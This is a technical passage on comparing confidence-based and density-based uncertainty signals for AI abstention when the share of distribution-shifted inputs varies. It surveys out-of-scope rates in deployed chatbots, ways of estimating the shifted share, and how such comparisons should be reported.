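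More in-domain data can't replace that guess. Franc and colleagues prove that no algorithm trained only on in-domain examples can guarantee a nearly optimal rule for every possible kind of shift. Shifted inputs could lie anywhere, even among the familiar ones, without changing the training set, so any hybrid trained this way relies on an assumption about where they lie.

The remedy is to add unlabeled inputs that include some shift, such as recorded requests from a running system. Franc and colleagues train a small classifier to tell in-domain examples from recorded inputs, and calculate L from its output. Their weighted sum averaged 5.8 on the five ImageNet tests when half of the recorded images were shifted. SIRC with the residual, which uses only in-domain data, averaged 12.1, hardly better than softmax's 12.7.

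This is a favourable test, because the recorded and test images came from the same collections. Narasimhan and colleagues tried outliers from a different source, with mixed results:

| Shifted images in the test | Softmax | Hybrid fitted with other outliers | Hybrid using in-domain data and the residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.318 | 0.289 | **0.204** |
| Resized LSUN scenes | 0.392 | **0.187** | 0.296 |

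The outliers helped a lot on the scenes and much less on the house numbers. A recorded sample with only 10% shifted images was enough for the fitted hybrid to do best on five of seven test sets, as long as the sample contained the right kind of shift.

If the recorded sample has the current mix and the model is always wrong on shifted inputs, ranking doesn't require a separate estimate of π. Let M(x) be the density of recorded inputs near x divided by the density of in-domain inputs there, which equals 1 − π + πL(x). The probability that the answer is right is then

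1 − r(x) = (1 − π) × [1 − e_in(x)] / M(x)

The factor (1 − π) is the same for every input, so the system can rank by [1 − e_in(x)]/M(x). For inputs A and B, this gives the correct order at both mixes. But M(x) depends on the mix during the recording period, so the operator must re-estimate M(x) when the mix changes.

### Ranks computed within the test batch

A hybrid score can also depend on the mix if it uses ranks computed from the test batch. In the percentile-rank sum of Ren and colleagues, for example, each input's score would then depend on how many shifted inputs the batch contains.

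Suppose every shifted input is farther from the training data than every in-domain input, and the confidence signal has the same distribution in both domains. A higher percentile rank means more uncertainty. Input P's distance falls between those of the two groups, and its percentile rank by confidence is 30. Input Q has the median in-domain distance, and its percentile rank by confidence is 70.

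| Shifted share of the batch | P: confidence + distance | Q: confidence + distance | More uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 + 90 = 120 | 70 + 45 = 115 | P |
| 50% | 30 + 50 = 80 | 70 + 25 = 95 | Q |
| 90% | 30 + 10 = 40 | 70 + 5 = 75 | Q |

P and Q have swapped order even though neither input has changed. Shifted inputs fill the top of the distance ranking and push P and Q together at the bottom, so the difference in their distances counts for less. If P's greater distance means a higher density ratio, the ideal score would instead give that difference more weight as the shifted share rises.

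To prevent this, the ranks should come from a fixed reference sample, stored with the system and used for every test. The system can then also score a single request without a batch. If the sample is purely in-domain, every input further away than its most distant example gets the top rank, so the hybrid no longer separates near shifts from far ones. Including a stated share of shifted inputs in the sample keeps more of that difference. Another option is to standardise the density signal with the in-domain mean and standard deviation, as SIRC does, so that an input ten standard deviations out still scores higher than an equally confident one at five.

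## What mixes do deployed systems meet, and how can the mix be estimated?

Anyone who sets the weight in a hybrid score, or chooses between confidence and density, needs a value for the shifted share π, but few operators publish one. The best figures come from chatbots with a fixed list of supported requests, because a person can check whether a message asks for something on the list. Messages that don't, which researchers call out-of-scope, are a useful but imperfect stand-in for shifted inputs.

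### Out-of-scope requests in real traffic

Arora, Chaturvedi and colleagues (*HINT3*, 2020) collected the first messages that users sent to three live customer-service chatbots over 15 days. Arora, Jain and Merugu (*Intent Detection in the Age of LLMs*, 2024) used requests from a deployed shopping assistant at Amazon. Lizée, Beaucoté and colleagues (*Conversational Medical AI*, 2024) tested an assistant for three weeks in the medical chat service of the insurer Alan. *Optimally Summarizing Data by Small Fact Sets* (2021) describes a public voice-search tool for three datasets. *Participatory Development and Pilot Testing of an Adolescent Health Promotion Chatbot* describes a two-week pilot with 60 users.

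| System | Sample | Outside its scope |
|---|---|---|
| Mattress shop chatbot | 397 first messages | 42% |
| Fitness supplement chatbot | 991 first messages | 54% |
| Online gaming chatbot | 983 first messages | 72% |
| Shopping assistant, first dataset | 466 requests | 27% |
| Shopping assistant, second dataset | 894 requests | 10% |
| Medical chat assistant | 1,566 conversations | 41% |
| Voice search | data requests among 150 queries | about a third |
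| Adolescent health chatbot | 307 questions | 61% small talk |

The shares range from 10% to 72%, so no single value is typical. They also measure different things. Amazon's researchers prepared their data splits for experiments, so the 27% and 10% may not match the shares in real traffic. At Alan, the assistant decided which conversations were in scope, and company policy set some of the limits. For example, Alan switched the assistant off in psychological emergencies, whether or not the model could have handled them.

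Many of the out-of-scope messages in HINT3 concern the same business as the supported ones. For example, one customer of the supplement shop asked whether a diabetic could take a product. Such near shifts are hard for a density signal to detect. The researchers also marked every message in a non-Latin script or a mixture of languages as out-of-scope, which raises the out-of-scope share. Their annotators agreed on only 73% to 80% of the labels, partly because some categories overlapped.

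No study seems to have measured what share of a hospital's clinical documents is shifted. *Generalization of finetuned transformer language models to new clinical contexts* shows why it is hard to decide which documents count as shifted. A model trained on epilepsy specialists' notes did worse on notes by non-specialists, but extracted seizure frequencies and dates about equally well from specialists' notes at another university. Counting every document from another institution as shifted would therefore miss the difference that mattered here, which was whether a specialist wrote the note.

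Abstention rates don't measure the share of unfamiliar inputs a system meets. In *Using ensembles and distillation to optimize the deployment of deep learning models*, one system classified cancer pathology reports in several ways. It kept 99% of its answers about tumour behaviour but only 24% of its answers about tissue type. Both tasks used the same reports, so the difference reflects how hard the tasks were, not the share of unfamiliar reports.

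### What counts as shifted for a broadly trained model?

A request can lie outside a product's scope and still be easy for the model behind it. *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation* (2026) examines a company assistant that chooses a product area and then searches that area's documentation. For a few requests, the assistant chose no area and answered from the model's own knowledge. Some of these were general programming questions, such as how to create a table of data in Spark, which a current language model can answer without documentation. Others belonged to a supported area that the assistant failed to recognise.

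Deployed systems can also fail on familiar topics. *WaLLM* (2025) studied a general-purpose assistant on WhatsApp and judged about 9% of its answers unacceptable. These answers concerned current news, product details, online content, local context and the assistant's own design. Such questions are hard because the assistant lacks the information, not because the topic is unusual. A question about this week's election probably has almost the same embedding as one about an election in the training data, so embedding distance would be of little use for detecting the error.

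Recent studies of assistant usage count topics and purposes, not shifted inputs. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) found that personal conversations made up 55% to 64% of use in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Topic shares also depend heavily on whose conversations researchers collect. In *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), self-expression accounted for 41% of non-work conversations in the Australian part of WildChat, a collection of chatbot logs, but 11% in OpenAI's global usage data. Nobody seems to have published the share of shifted inputs for a general assistant, and such a figure would mean little without a definition of shift.

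Even for a narrow product, the definition can change the answer more than twentyfold. Schneider, Mercier and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Fallbacks Are Failures*, studied a smartwatch assistant for older and chronically ill people. For 6–7% of requests, its confidence fell below a threshold and it gave a fallback reply. The researchers labelled 3,030 distinct utterances that had triggered this reply:

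- 71% were unintended speech, such as a television in the background
- 24% were requests that the assistant supported
- 3% were clear requests that it did not support
- 2% were vague or contained several requests

If the traffic had the same proportions, unsupported requests that triggered a fallback would make up about 0.2% of all inputs. Adding unintended speech would raise the figure to about 5%. Neither figure includes shifted inputs that the assistant accepted with high confidence.

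For comparing uncertainty signals, the most useful definition of a shifted input is an input from a source that the density signal's reference sample doesn't cover. This definition gives the π used in the formulas, but the operator must still measure how often the model gets such inputs wrong.

### Shares that benchmarks fix by design

Benchmark designers choose the share of out-of-scope inputs, often for convenience. *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (2019) introduced a standard example, CLINC150. It contains crowdsourced requests to a virtual assistant, with 150 supported intents (kinds of request) in ten domains. Of its 23,700 requests, 1,200 (5%) are out-of-scope. But the test set has 1,000 of these and 4,500 in-scope requests, according to *Agentic Clustering* (2026), so 18% of the test set is out-of-scope.

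Later researchers have used the same collection with very different mixes. *Discriminative Nearest Neighbor Few-Shot Intent Detection by Transferring Natural Language Inference* (2020) tested one domain at a time but kept the full out-of-scope set. In *Distinguish Sense from Nonsense* (2023), Qian, Qi and colleagues removed some intents from the supported list and counted requests for those intents as out of scope.

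| Version of the CLINC150 test | In-scope | Out-of-scope | Share out-of-scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-scope requests discarded | 4,500 | 0 | 0% |
| Standard test | 4,500 | 1,000 | 18% |
| All domains, some intents removed | 3,390 | 2,110 | 38% |
| One domain, full out-of-scope set | 450 | 1,000 | 69% |
| Banking only, some intents removed | 400 | 1,450 | 78% |

These differences are large enough to change which signal wins. In the invented example with a 30% in-domain error rate and no correct answers on shifted inputs, the crossover share was 31%, so confidence would win on the standard test and density would win on the single-domain one. *Beyond the Known* (2024) fixes several mixes, with splits of 25%, 50% and 75%. Kamath and colleagues used an even mix in their question-answering test.

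Even for real messages, the reported out-of-scope share varies. For the gaming chatbot in HINT3, it is 72% in the original counts, about 68% in *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (Zaera, Popa and colleagues, 2025), and 75% in the version by Qian and colleagues. In Qian and colleagues' version of the mattress data, the share is 60% instead of 42% because six intents were moved out of scope, although the messages are the same.

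### From the input mix to the error mix

Two systems with the same shifted share can make very different mistakes. If e_I is the error rate on in-domain inputs and e_S the error rate on shifted ones, the fraction of wrong answers that fall on shifted inputs is

π × e_S / [π × e_S + (1 − π) × e_I]

Suppose 5% of inputs are shifted and the model gets 60% of them wrong. In 10,000 inputs, that makes 300 errors on shifted inputs. If the model gets 5% of in-domain inputs wrong, it makes another 475 errors, so 39% of all errors fall on shifted inputs. If the in-domain error rate drops to 1%, there are only 95 in-domain errors, and the shifted share rises to 76%.

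This change alone can reverse a comparison. With the four pair AUROCs from the earlier invented example, the pooled results at a shifted share of 5% are:

| In-domain error rate | Errors on shifted inputs | AUROC of confidence | AUROC of density |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 39% | **0.81** | 0.70 |
| 1% | 76% | 0.77 | **0.85** |

An upgrade that makes the model better at its main task can therefore favour density, even though users ask the same questions. But if the error rate on shifted inputs also falls fivefold, from 60% to 12%, the error mix stays at 39%.

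The two mixes are only loosely connected in the HINT3 chatbots. The table combines the chatbots' message counts with the accuracies of three systems. The first is a BERT classifier with a threshold low enough that it rejects almost nothing, so the calculation counts all its answers to out-of-scope messages as wrong. The second, by Zaera and colleagues, passes uncertain messages to a fine-tuned Llama model that can label them out-of-scope. The third, by Arora, Jain and Merugu, uses the model Mistral 7B to choose an intent and then compares the message's embedding with training examples of that intent.

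| Chatbot | Out-of-scope inputs | Out-of-scope errors, BERT | Out-of-scope errors, Llama system | Out-of-scope errors, Mistral system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mattresses | 42% | 73% | 32% | 47% |
| Supplements | 54% | 88% | 64% | 50% |
| Gaming | 72% | 86% | 59% | 18% |

On the gaming messages, the error mix ranges from 18% to 86% even though the inputs are the same. The Mistral system recognised 95% of the out-of-scope messages but handled only 41% of the in-scope ones correctly, so most of its mistakes are in-domain. Some of these are supported requests that it wrongly rejected. Adding another distance score to such a system would probably help less than adding one to the BERT classifier. The error mix has to be measured on the complete system as it runs, including any filter already in place.

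### Estimating the share from a detector's flags

Most operators can count how often a shift detector flags an input, but this flag rate is not the shifted share. The detector misses some shifted inputs and flags some in-domain ones. Its true-positive rate (TPR) is the fraction of shifted inputs that it flags, and its false-positive rate (FPR) is the fraction of in-domain inputs that it flags. The overall flag rate q is then

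q = π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR

Solving for the shifted share gives

π = (q − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Suppose a detector flags 12% of traffic and has a false positive rate of 5%. If its true positive rate is 80%, about 9% of the traffic is shifted. If its true positive rate is only 50%, the shifted share is about 16%.

Real detectors differ at least that much. *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* (2026) compared three on CLINC150: the language model Claude, the smaller model RoBERTa and a classifier based on word counts. The FPRs below follow from the paper's TPRs and F1 scores if the test used the standard split. The last column shows what each detector would flag if 10% of the traffic were truly shifted.

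| Detector | TPR | FPR | Flag rate at π = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 85.6% | 3.5% | 11.7% |
| RoBERTa | 58.1% | 0.2% | 6.0% |
| Word counts | 36.4% | 1.0% | 4.5% |

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade answers, and adds a confidence interval that allows for errors in the measured TPR and FPR. Those errors often affect the width of the interval more than the amount of traffic does. With 100,000 inputs and 200 labelled examples of each kind to measure the two rates, the paper's large-sample variance formula gives a margin of about 4 percentage points for the 9% estimate and 6 for the 16% estimate.

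In the 9% case, nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the FPR, because most of the traffic is in-domain. Using 340 in-domain examples and 60 shifted ones instead of 200 of each reduces the margin from 3.7 to 3.1 points. Lee and colleagues suggest first labelling a small pilot sample, such as ten examples of each kind, and using the results to decide how to divide the rest.

The formula assumes that both rates are the same in the traffic as in the labelled examples. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) studies what happens when they differ. The formula multiplies any mismatch by 1/(TPR − FPR), and the variance grows with the square of that factor. In a comparison of two models on biology questions, reusing one model's error rates for the other gave a confident estimate with the wrong sign.

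For shifted inputs, the TPR is the weaker assumption, because it depends on the kind of shift and nobody can measure it for a kind that has not appeared yet. Qian and colleagues trained one classifier with an extra class for out-of-scope requests. On average, it caught 93% of those from the same domain as the supported requests, but only 33% of those from other domains. The two averages cover partly different datasets, but the gap is large. With q = 12% and an FPR of 5%, a TPR of 93% would mean that 8% of inputs are shifted, while a TPR of 33% would mean that 25% are.

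### Using unlabelled traffic without a known detection rate

A second approach doesn't require the TPR. The operator trains a classifier to distinguish known in-domain examples from unlabelled traffic, then looks at the inputs it scores as most typical of the training domain. Suppose 40% of fresh in-domain examples score above some threshold, but only 36% of the traffic does. Then at most 36/40 = 90% of the traffic is in-domain, so at least 10% is shifted.

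If no shifted inputs score above the threshold, the answer is exactly 10%. *Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning* (2021) develops this idea by searching for the threshold with the lowest ratio while allowing for sampling error. Very high thresholds leave few examples, which makes their ratios noisy, and taking the lowest of many noisy ratios would exaggerate the shifted share.

Estimating the share requires some assumption of this kind. *Mixture Proportion Estimation via Kernel Embedding of Distributions* (2016) notes that the data alone do not determine the share, because the shifted inputs might include some that look exactly like in-domain ones. Narasimhan and colleagues likewise call the share hard to estimate without assumptions. The in-domain examples must also be current. If customers now phrase the same requests differently, the classifier will treat the new phrasing as evidence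 of shift.

### Checking a random sample by hand

The most direct method is to draw inputs at random and have people label them. If 40 of 400 inputs are shifted, the estimate is 10%, and the 95% margin is

1.96 × √(0.10 × 0.90 / 400) = 0.029

or about 3 points. This needs no detector, but it does require a truly random sample. HINT3, for example, contains only first messages, so its shares may not apply to later turns in a conversation. If many of the 400 inputs come from the same few users, the real margin is wider.

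The reviewers also need to apply the definition consistently, because their mistakes distort the estimated share just as a detector's do. If they wrongly mark 3% of in-domain inputs as shifted and correctly mark 90% of the shifted ones, then when they mark 10% of all inputs as shifted, the true share is (10 − 3)/(90 − 3), or about 8%.

The same audit can measure the error mix if the reviewers also check the answers, but much less precisely. Suppose the model got 24 of the 40 shifted inputs and 18 of the 360 in-domain inputs wrong. Shifted inputs would account for 57% of the 42 errors, with a margin of error of 15 points. Reducing that margin to 5 points would take about 380 errors, which means checking roughly 3,600 inputs. Complaints are a poor substitute for checking answers, since users of the WhatsApp assistant in *WaLLM* left nearly two thirds of the unacceptable answers unchallenged.

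A detector can make the audit more efficient without any assumption about its TPR or FPR. Suppose it flags 12% of the traffic. Reviewers check 200 flagged inputs and find 124 shifted, then check 200 unflagged ones and find 4. Weighting each group by its share of the traffic gives

π = 0.12 × 124/200 + 0.88 × 4/200 = 9.2%

The margin is about 2 points, compared with 3 for a simple random sample of the same size. A poor detector would widen the margin but not bias the estimate.

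### Drift, bursts and user adaptation

Any estimate of the mix describes the period in which the operator collected the data, and the mix can change later. In the HINT3 data, for example, customers of the mattress shop asked how it would deliver during the Covid-19 lockdown. The designers had written no intent for these questions, and all four commercial or open-source platforms misclassified them as ordinary questions about delivery areas.

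New users can have the same effect. In *Patients' and healthcare professionals' experiences with implementing the Rosa chatbot*, Siglen, Høberg Vetti and colleagues (2025) gave newly diagnosed cancer patients a chatbot about hereditary cancer that healthy people had used before. The patients also asked about prognosis, treatment and surgery, which the chatbot did not cover. Its fallback rate rose from 9.7% to 13.3%, while the error rate among the questions it tried to answer rose from 1.8% to 7.5%. An operator who monitored only the fallback rate would have missed the larger rise in errors.

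The makeup of the flagged inputs can also change while their number stays about the same. *Quantitative User Data From a Chatbot Developed for Women With Gestational Diabetes* compares two periods about a year apart, with 156 and 170 unanswered questions. The proportion about gestational diabetes, the chatbot's main subject, rose from 26% to 42%. Applying the first period's proportions to the second would have underestimated how often the chatbot failed within its own domain.

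For general assistants, a stable mix of uses in one country is little evidence that the mix is stable in another. *How People Use ChatGPT* found that the split between work and other conversations had been stable since mid-2024 in India, Nigeria and Pakistan. In Brazil, the split went from nearly even in early 2023 to about 80% non-work.

A burst of one kind of question is harder to see in an average. *Learnings from a Large-Scale Deployment of an LLM-Powered Expert-in-the-Loop Healthcare Chatbot* (2024) reports that one day in the typical pattern of use accounted for 38% of logistical questions but 14% of medical ones. Based on the average number of questions per participant, logistical questions made up about 53% of all questions that day and 23% on the other days.

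Suppose a system gets the same amount of traffic every day, and shifted inputs make up 5% of it on 27 days of a month and 50% on the other three. The monthly average is 9.5%, which is not the share on any single day. In the earlier example where density won when the shifted share was between 21% and 83%, confidence would be the better signal on the 27 days and density on the other three. More than half of the month's shifted inputs arrive in those three days.

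Users also respond to the system. In *How Helpful is LLM Assistance in Network Operations?* (2026), specialists who had been told little about a chatbot's abilities tended to ask it for things it could not do, such as testing whether a network address was reachable. Clearer instructions would probably have lowered the share of such requests. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) found that individual users used ChatGPT for a steadily wider range of topics, including health and mental health. In the adolescent pilot, 40 of the 60 users asked nothing more after a wrong answer. A new abstention rule can therefore change the traffic it was designed for, as people rephrase refused questions, stop asking them or leave.

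Repeated audits detect large changes but not small ones. With two samples of 400, the difference between their estimates has a margin of about 4 points, so a rise from 10% to 13% could easily be missed. The flag rate takes less work to follow every day, but it also moves when the detector changes. When Qian and colleagues tried a new detection method on live traffic, the top confidence changed by less than 10% for more than 85% of requests. The larger changes in the other requests could move some of them across a fixed threshold and alter the flag rate, even if users were asking the same questions.

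## How should a comparison of uncertainty signals be reported?

The share of shifted inputs differs between deployments and changes over time, so a comparison made at one mix is of limited use to others unless they can recalculate it for their own. Doctors have a similar problem with diagnostic tests, and medical researchers have been writing about it since 1978.

### The same problem in diagnostic medicine

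A test's sensitivity is the fraction of ill people it detects, and its specificity is the fraction of healthy people it clears. Both can change with the patients in the study. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) illustrates this with two imaginary studies of one test for bacterial infection. In the first, which compares 40 infected patients from a hospital's ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 orthopaedic patients, sensitivity and specificity are both 97%. In the second, which samples the general population, sensitivity is 72% and specificity is 92%.

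Suppose 10% of a family doctor's patients with these symptoms have a bacterial infection. A positive result then means a 78% chance of infection using the first study's figures, and 50% using the second's. The two results differ even though both calculations use the correct infection rate, because the hospital study had few borderline cases, which are the ones a test gets wrong.

A comparison of uncertainty signals that includes only far shifts resembles the hospital study. Someone whose data has a different share of shifted inputs can adjust for the share, but not for the missing near shifts. The choice of which cases to include can have a large effect in real data too. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* cites a meta-analysis of MRI scans for ruptured breast implants, in which measured accuracy was 14 times higher in studies of patients who had symptoms.

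Under STARD, the reporting standard for diagnostic accuracy studies, authors should describe their participants in detail, including how severe their disease was. A newer version, STARD-AI, adds the origin of the data and how people labelled it, according to *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology*. But *TRIAGE* notes that papers on diagnostic AI often leave out how the researchers chose a threshold and how subgroups differed.

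### What to publish

For uncertainty signals, a comparable report would give:

- the source and size of each test group, with near and far shifts kept apart
- the model's accuracy in each group, and the rule for counting an answer as right
- each signal's AUROC for each kind of pair
- AURC and PRR over a stated range of shifted shares, with the crossover shares marked
- the data used to fit the density signal, choose hybrid weights and set thresholds, including the shifted share of that data
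- intervals from resampling

The first three items are enough to recalculate AUROC at any mix. With in-domain, near and far groups, there are nine kinds of pair instead of four.

AURC needs more detail, because it isn't an average over pairs. At each threshold, let c_I and c_S be the fractions of in-domain and shifted inputs that the system answers. Let m_I and m_S be the fractions that it answers wrongly. The risk at a shifted share of π is then

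[(1 − π)m_I + πm_S] / [(1 − π)c_I + πc_S]

and the coverage is the denominator. The simplest way to publish these numbers is a file with one line per test item, giving its group, whether the answer was right, and each signal's score.

The rule for marking answers correct matters because researchers can choose one that favours their method. In *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) measured how often each method ranked in the top three on question-answering datasets. Perplexity did so 12.5% of the time when several language models judged the answers, but 44% of the time under the rule most favourable to it. Random labelling errors are less harmful than errors that depend on the answer, which can change the winner. If a fraction p of the labels flip at random, the errors multiply every lead in AUROC by 1 − 2p,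 so a 10% error rate reduces a lead of 0.06 to 0.048. Ielanskyi and colleagues recommend calculating the result separately for several judges and averaging. Using four judges roughly halved the spread of the estimates.

To get intervals, researchers should resample the items within each group many times and recalculate the difference between the signals at every share. They must keep both scores for an item together, and also keep related items together, such as questions about the same passage. The crossover share needs an interval too. If some resamples have no crossover, researchers should report how many.

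An interval calculated separately at each share is too narrow if someone picks the share after seeing the whole curve. Movahhedrad and colleagues give intervals that remain valid for any mix chosen afterwards, but they require a lot of data. In a simulation with three groups and a true reversal of about 0.04 AUROC, their better method confirmed the reversal in all 500 repetitions with 32,000 examples per group, but in only 32 of the 500 with 8,000 per group. Many real comparisons will have to be reported as "unresolved", which their procedure allows alongside "certified" and "reversal".

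### A specimen with the invented example

The earlier example gave only the pair AUROCs for a model that is right on 90% of in-domain inputs and 30% of shifted ones. The counts below, also invented, divide 1,000 test items from each domain into three uncertainty bands and reproduce all eight pair AUROCs to two decimals.

| Signal | Items | Low uncertainty | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | in-domain right | 720 | 180 | 0 |
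| Confidence | in-domain wrong | 15 | 60 | 25 |
| Confidence | shifted right | 120 | 180 | 0 |
| Confidence | shifted wrong | 280 | 70 | 350 |
| Density | in-domain right | 630 | 270 | 0 |
| Density | in-domain wrong | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| Density | shifted right | 0 | 120 | 180 |
| Density | shifted wrong | 7 | 203 | 490 |

If the order within each band is random, the counts give these results. Each cell has confidence first and density second.

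| Measure | π = 10% | π = 50% | π = 90% | Density wins at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | **0.80**, 0.71 | 0.74, **0.80** | **0.68**, 0.64 | 21% to 83% |
| AURC | **0.070**, 0.097 | 0.274, **0.200** | 0.563, **0.503** | 19% to 98% |
| PRR | **0.61**, 0.43 | 0.41, **0.65** | 0.21, **0.37** | 19% to 98% |

When 90% of the test inputs are shifted, confidence has the better AUROC but density has the better AURC. Confidence puts 40% of the wrong shifted answers in its lowest-uncertainty band, so 58% of the answers in that band are wrong at this mix. AURC heavily penalises errors among the answers ranked least uncertain.

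The table has no intervals because the counts don't show how the two signals scored each item. With real data, the item-level file would include both scores.

The table compares density and confidence as signals for deciding when to abstain. A fair summary would be that, for a model with 90% accuracy in-domain and 30% on shifted inputs, density has the better AUROC when 21% to 83% of inputs are shifted, and confidence has the better AUROC otherwise. Reporting only that density has an AUROC of 0.80 against 0.74 for confidence would omit that these figures apply only to an even mix.

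It also helps to state how far the tested mix is from the nearest crossover. The even mix is 29 percentage points from a crossover in AUROC. Movahhedrad and colleagues calculate this kind of distance for several groups. In all four tasks, the probability of Stable LM 2 12B's whole answer beat a score based on agreement between its sampled answers. But starting from equal shares, moving 13% of the inputs to other tasks was enough to put the whole-answer probability one AUROC point behind in one half of the data. In the other half, it took 17%.

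When there are many groups, testing a few mixes can miss a reversal, so Movahhedrad and colleagues add a correction for the gaps between tested mixes. They applied it to 15 types of image corruption. In 14 comparisons, one score had won on every type in a first set of images. On a second set, they certified 10 of these winners for all mixes, found a reversal for one, and left three unresolved.

### Choosing when the share is uncertain

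Suppose an operator knows only that between 5% and 40% of requests are shifted, and that staff can check three requests in ten. The system then answers 7,000 of every 10,000 requests. For each share, the operator counts the wrong answers each signal would let through and subtracts the lower count from both. The difference is a signal's shortfall. The specimen counts give:

| Shifted share | Wrong answers, confidence | Wrong answers, density | Shortfall of confidence | Shortfall of density |
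|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 275 | 642 | 0 | 367 |
| 10% | 414 | 689 | 0 | 275 |
| 20% | 762 | 834 | 0 | 72 |
| 30% | 1,115 | 1,050 | 65 | 0 |
| 40% | 1,470 | 1,333 | 137 | 0 |

The largest shortfall is 137 for confidence and 367 for density, so confidence is the safer choice. If an audit narrowed the range to between 20% and 40%, the largest shortfalls would be 137 and 72, and density would be safer. A hybrid that let through 100 more wrong answers than the better signal at every share would never win a comparison, but over the wider range its largest shortfall would be 100, less than either signal's.

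Decision theorists call this rule minimax regret. *Minimax-Regret Sample Selection in Randomized Experiments* (2024) uses it to choose how many people to recruit from each subgroup for a trial. The resulting sample did better than a nearly proportional one under two of three sets of assumptions about the subgroups, and about equally well under the third.

The rule's weakness is that an unlikely end of the range can decide the result. Suppose the operator thinks the share is either 5% or 40%, and that 40% is four times as likely. The expected shortfall is 110 for confidence and 73 for density, so density is better on average. When past audits give some idea of how often each share occurs, the average is a better guide than the rule.

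### When one kind of mistake costs more

Two signals can let through similar numbers of mistakes but very different kinds. At a shifted share of 10%, the specimen's 414 wrong answers under confidence consist of 135 in-domain errors and 279 errors on shifted inputs. Density lets through 631 and 58. If each error on a shifted input costs w times as much as an in-domain one, the totals are

- confidence: 135 + 279w
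- density: 631 + 58w

The density signal has the lower weighted error once w, the weight of one kind of error relative to the other, exceeds about 2.2. Listing the two kinds of error separately lets operators choose their own w, whereas a single error rate weights both kinds equally.

Narasimhan and colleagues tested their image classifier on sets in which half of the images were shifted, and varied the weight given to accepting a shifted image relative to an in-domain mistake. When the shifted images were house numbers and both errors counted equally, softmax had a lower (better) area under the risk-coverage curve than the trained shift detector, 0.261 against 0.303. When accepting a shifted image counted nine times as much as an in-domain mistake, the detector did better, with 0.289 against 0.350 for softmax. The ranking reversed in the same way when the shifted images were scenes.

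### Thresholds chosen before the shifted inputs arrive

The comparisons so far let each signal choose its threshold afresh at every mix. A deployed system usually keeps the threshold that someone set in advance, often on in-domain data. Suppose that in the specimen this threshold is the top of the lowest band:

| Shifted share | Answered, confidence | Wrong among answers | Answered, density | Wrong among answers |
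|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 74% | 2% | 69% | 9% |
| 10% | 70% | 6% | 62% | 9% |
| 50% | 57% | 26% | 35% | 10% |

When the mix changes and the threshold stays fixed, the error rate among the answers the system gives rises from 2% to 26% if the signal is confidence. If the signal is density, the error rate hardly changes, but the system withholds 65% of its answers instead of 31%, which could overwhelm the people who check them. A risk-coverage curve at the new mix wouldn't show either problem, since it doesn't mark where the old threshold falls. Reports should therefore give the coverage and risk that a fixed threshold produces at each share of shifted inputs.

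*Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* tested frozen thresholds with 19 uncertainty methods on two models from 2024. The researchers set each threshold on 500 labelled answers so that it would catch a target fraction of wrong answers. They then measured how far the actual fraction on TriviaQA was from the target. These are the average gaps for Llama 3 8B, in percentage points:

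| Method | Threshold set on TriviaQA | Set on other factual questions | Set on school mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average token log-probability | 3.0 | 9.3 | 10.3 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 3.5 | 8.7 | 25.5 |
| Eccentricity (disagreement between sampled answers) | 4.0 | 3.7 | 6.9 |

With GPT-4o-mini, the average log-probability had a gap of about five points whether the threshold came from TriviaQA or from mathematics, so the damage depends on the model as well as the method. None of the 19 methods measures distance to the training data, so the study can't show how well density thresholds transfer between datasets.

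Even an extreme shift doesn't guarantee abstention. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) tested image classifiers on pictures made of random pixels. Every method accepted some of these pictures on at least one of the 20 datasets.

### Current guidance for language models

Government guidance covers parts of such a report. In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published AI 800-2, a draft on benchmark evaluations of language models, as NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* explains. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft suggests reporting item-level results alongside aggregate ones and qualifying the claims made from them. The Princeton researchers also point out that the draft doesn't cover recording a system's confidence and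 comparing it with its results.

In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which includes government bodies from ten members, among them the EU, Japan and the United States, published guidance for outside evaluators. *Best Practice* (2026) recommends stating an evaluation's purpose before running it, matching the conditions of real use, and checking automatic graders against human judgements. It does not cover how to interpret results.

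More specialised work on uncertainty focuses on metrics. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) proposes seven, covering ranking, calibration and coverage, and applies them to answers produced with and without written reasoning. But adding metrics doesn't solve the problem of the mix. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) point out that a score which always equals the model's overall accuracy is perfectly calibrated but can't rank answers. In the specimen, that score would be 60% at an even mix. It would have no calibration error on the whole test set, but it would be 30 points too low in-domain and 30 points too high on shifted inputs.

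There seems to be no official standard for comparing uncertainty signals across mixes. The closest is the procedure of Movahhedrad and colleagues, in which authors declare the permitted mixes beforehand. A simpler step is to show results with and without the shifted inputs. *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (2024) does this by plotting the two risk-coverage curves side by side.

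### Objections to reporting several mixes

People who run leaderboards need one number per method. They could fix a range of shares of shifted inputs in advance and rank methods by their average score or largest shortfall across it. *Appraising Artificial Intelligence Studies in Dental and Maxillofacial Imaging* similarly allows medical reviewers to use a preset rule to pick one estimate per study for a summary, but not to replace the other assessments a review needs. Ielanskyi and colleagues propose the Elo rating used for chess players, which combines the results of many pairwise comparisons between methods.

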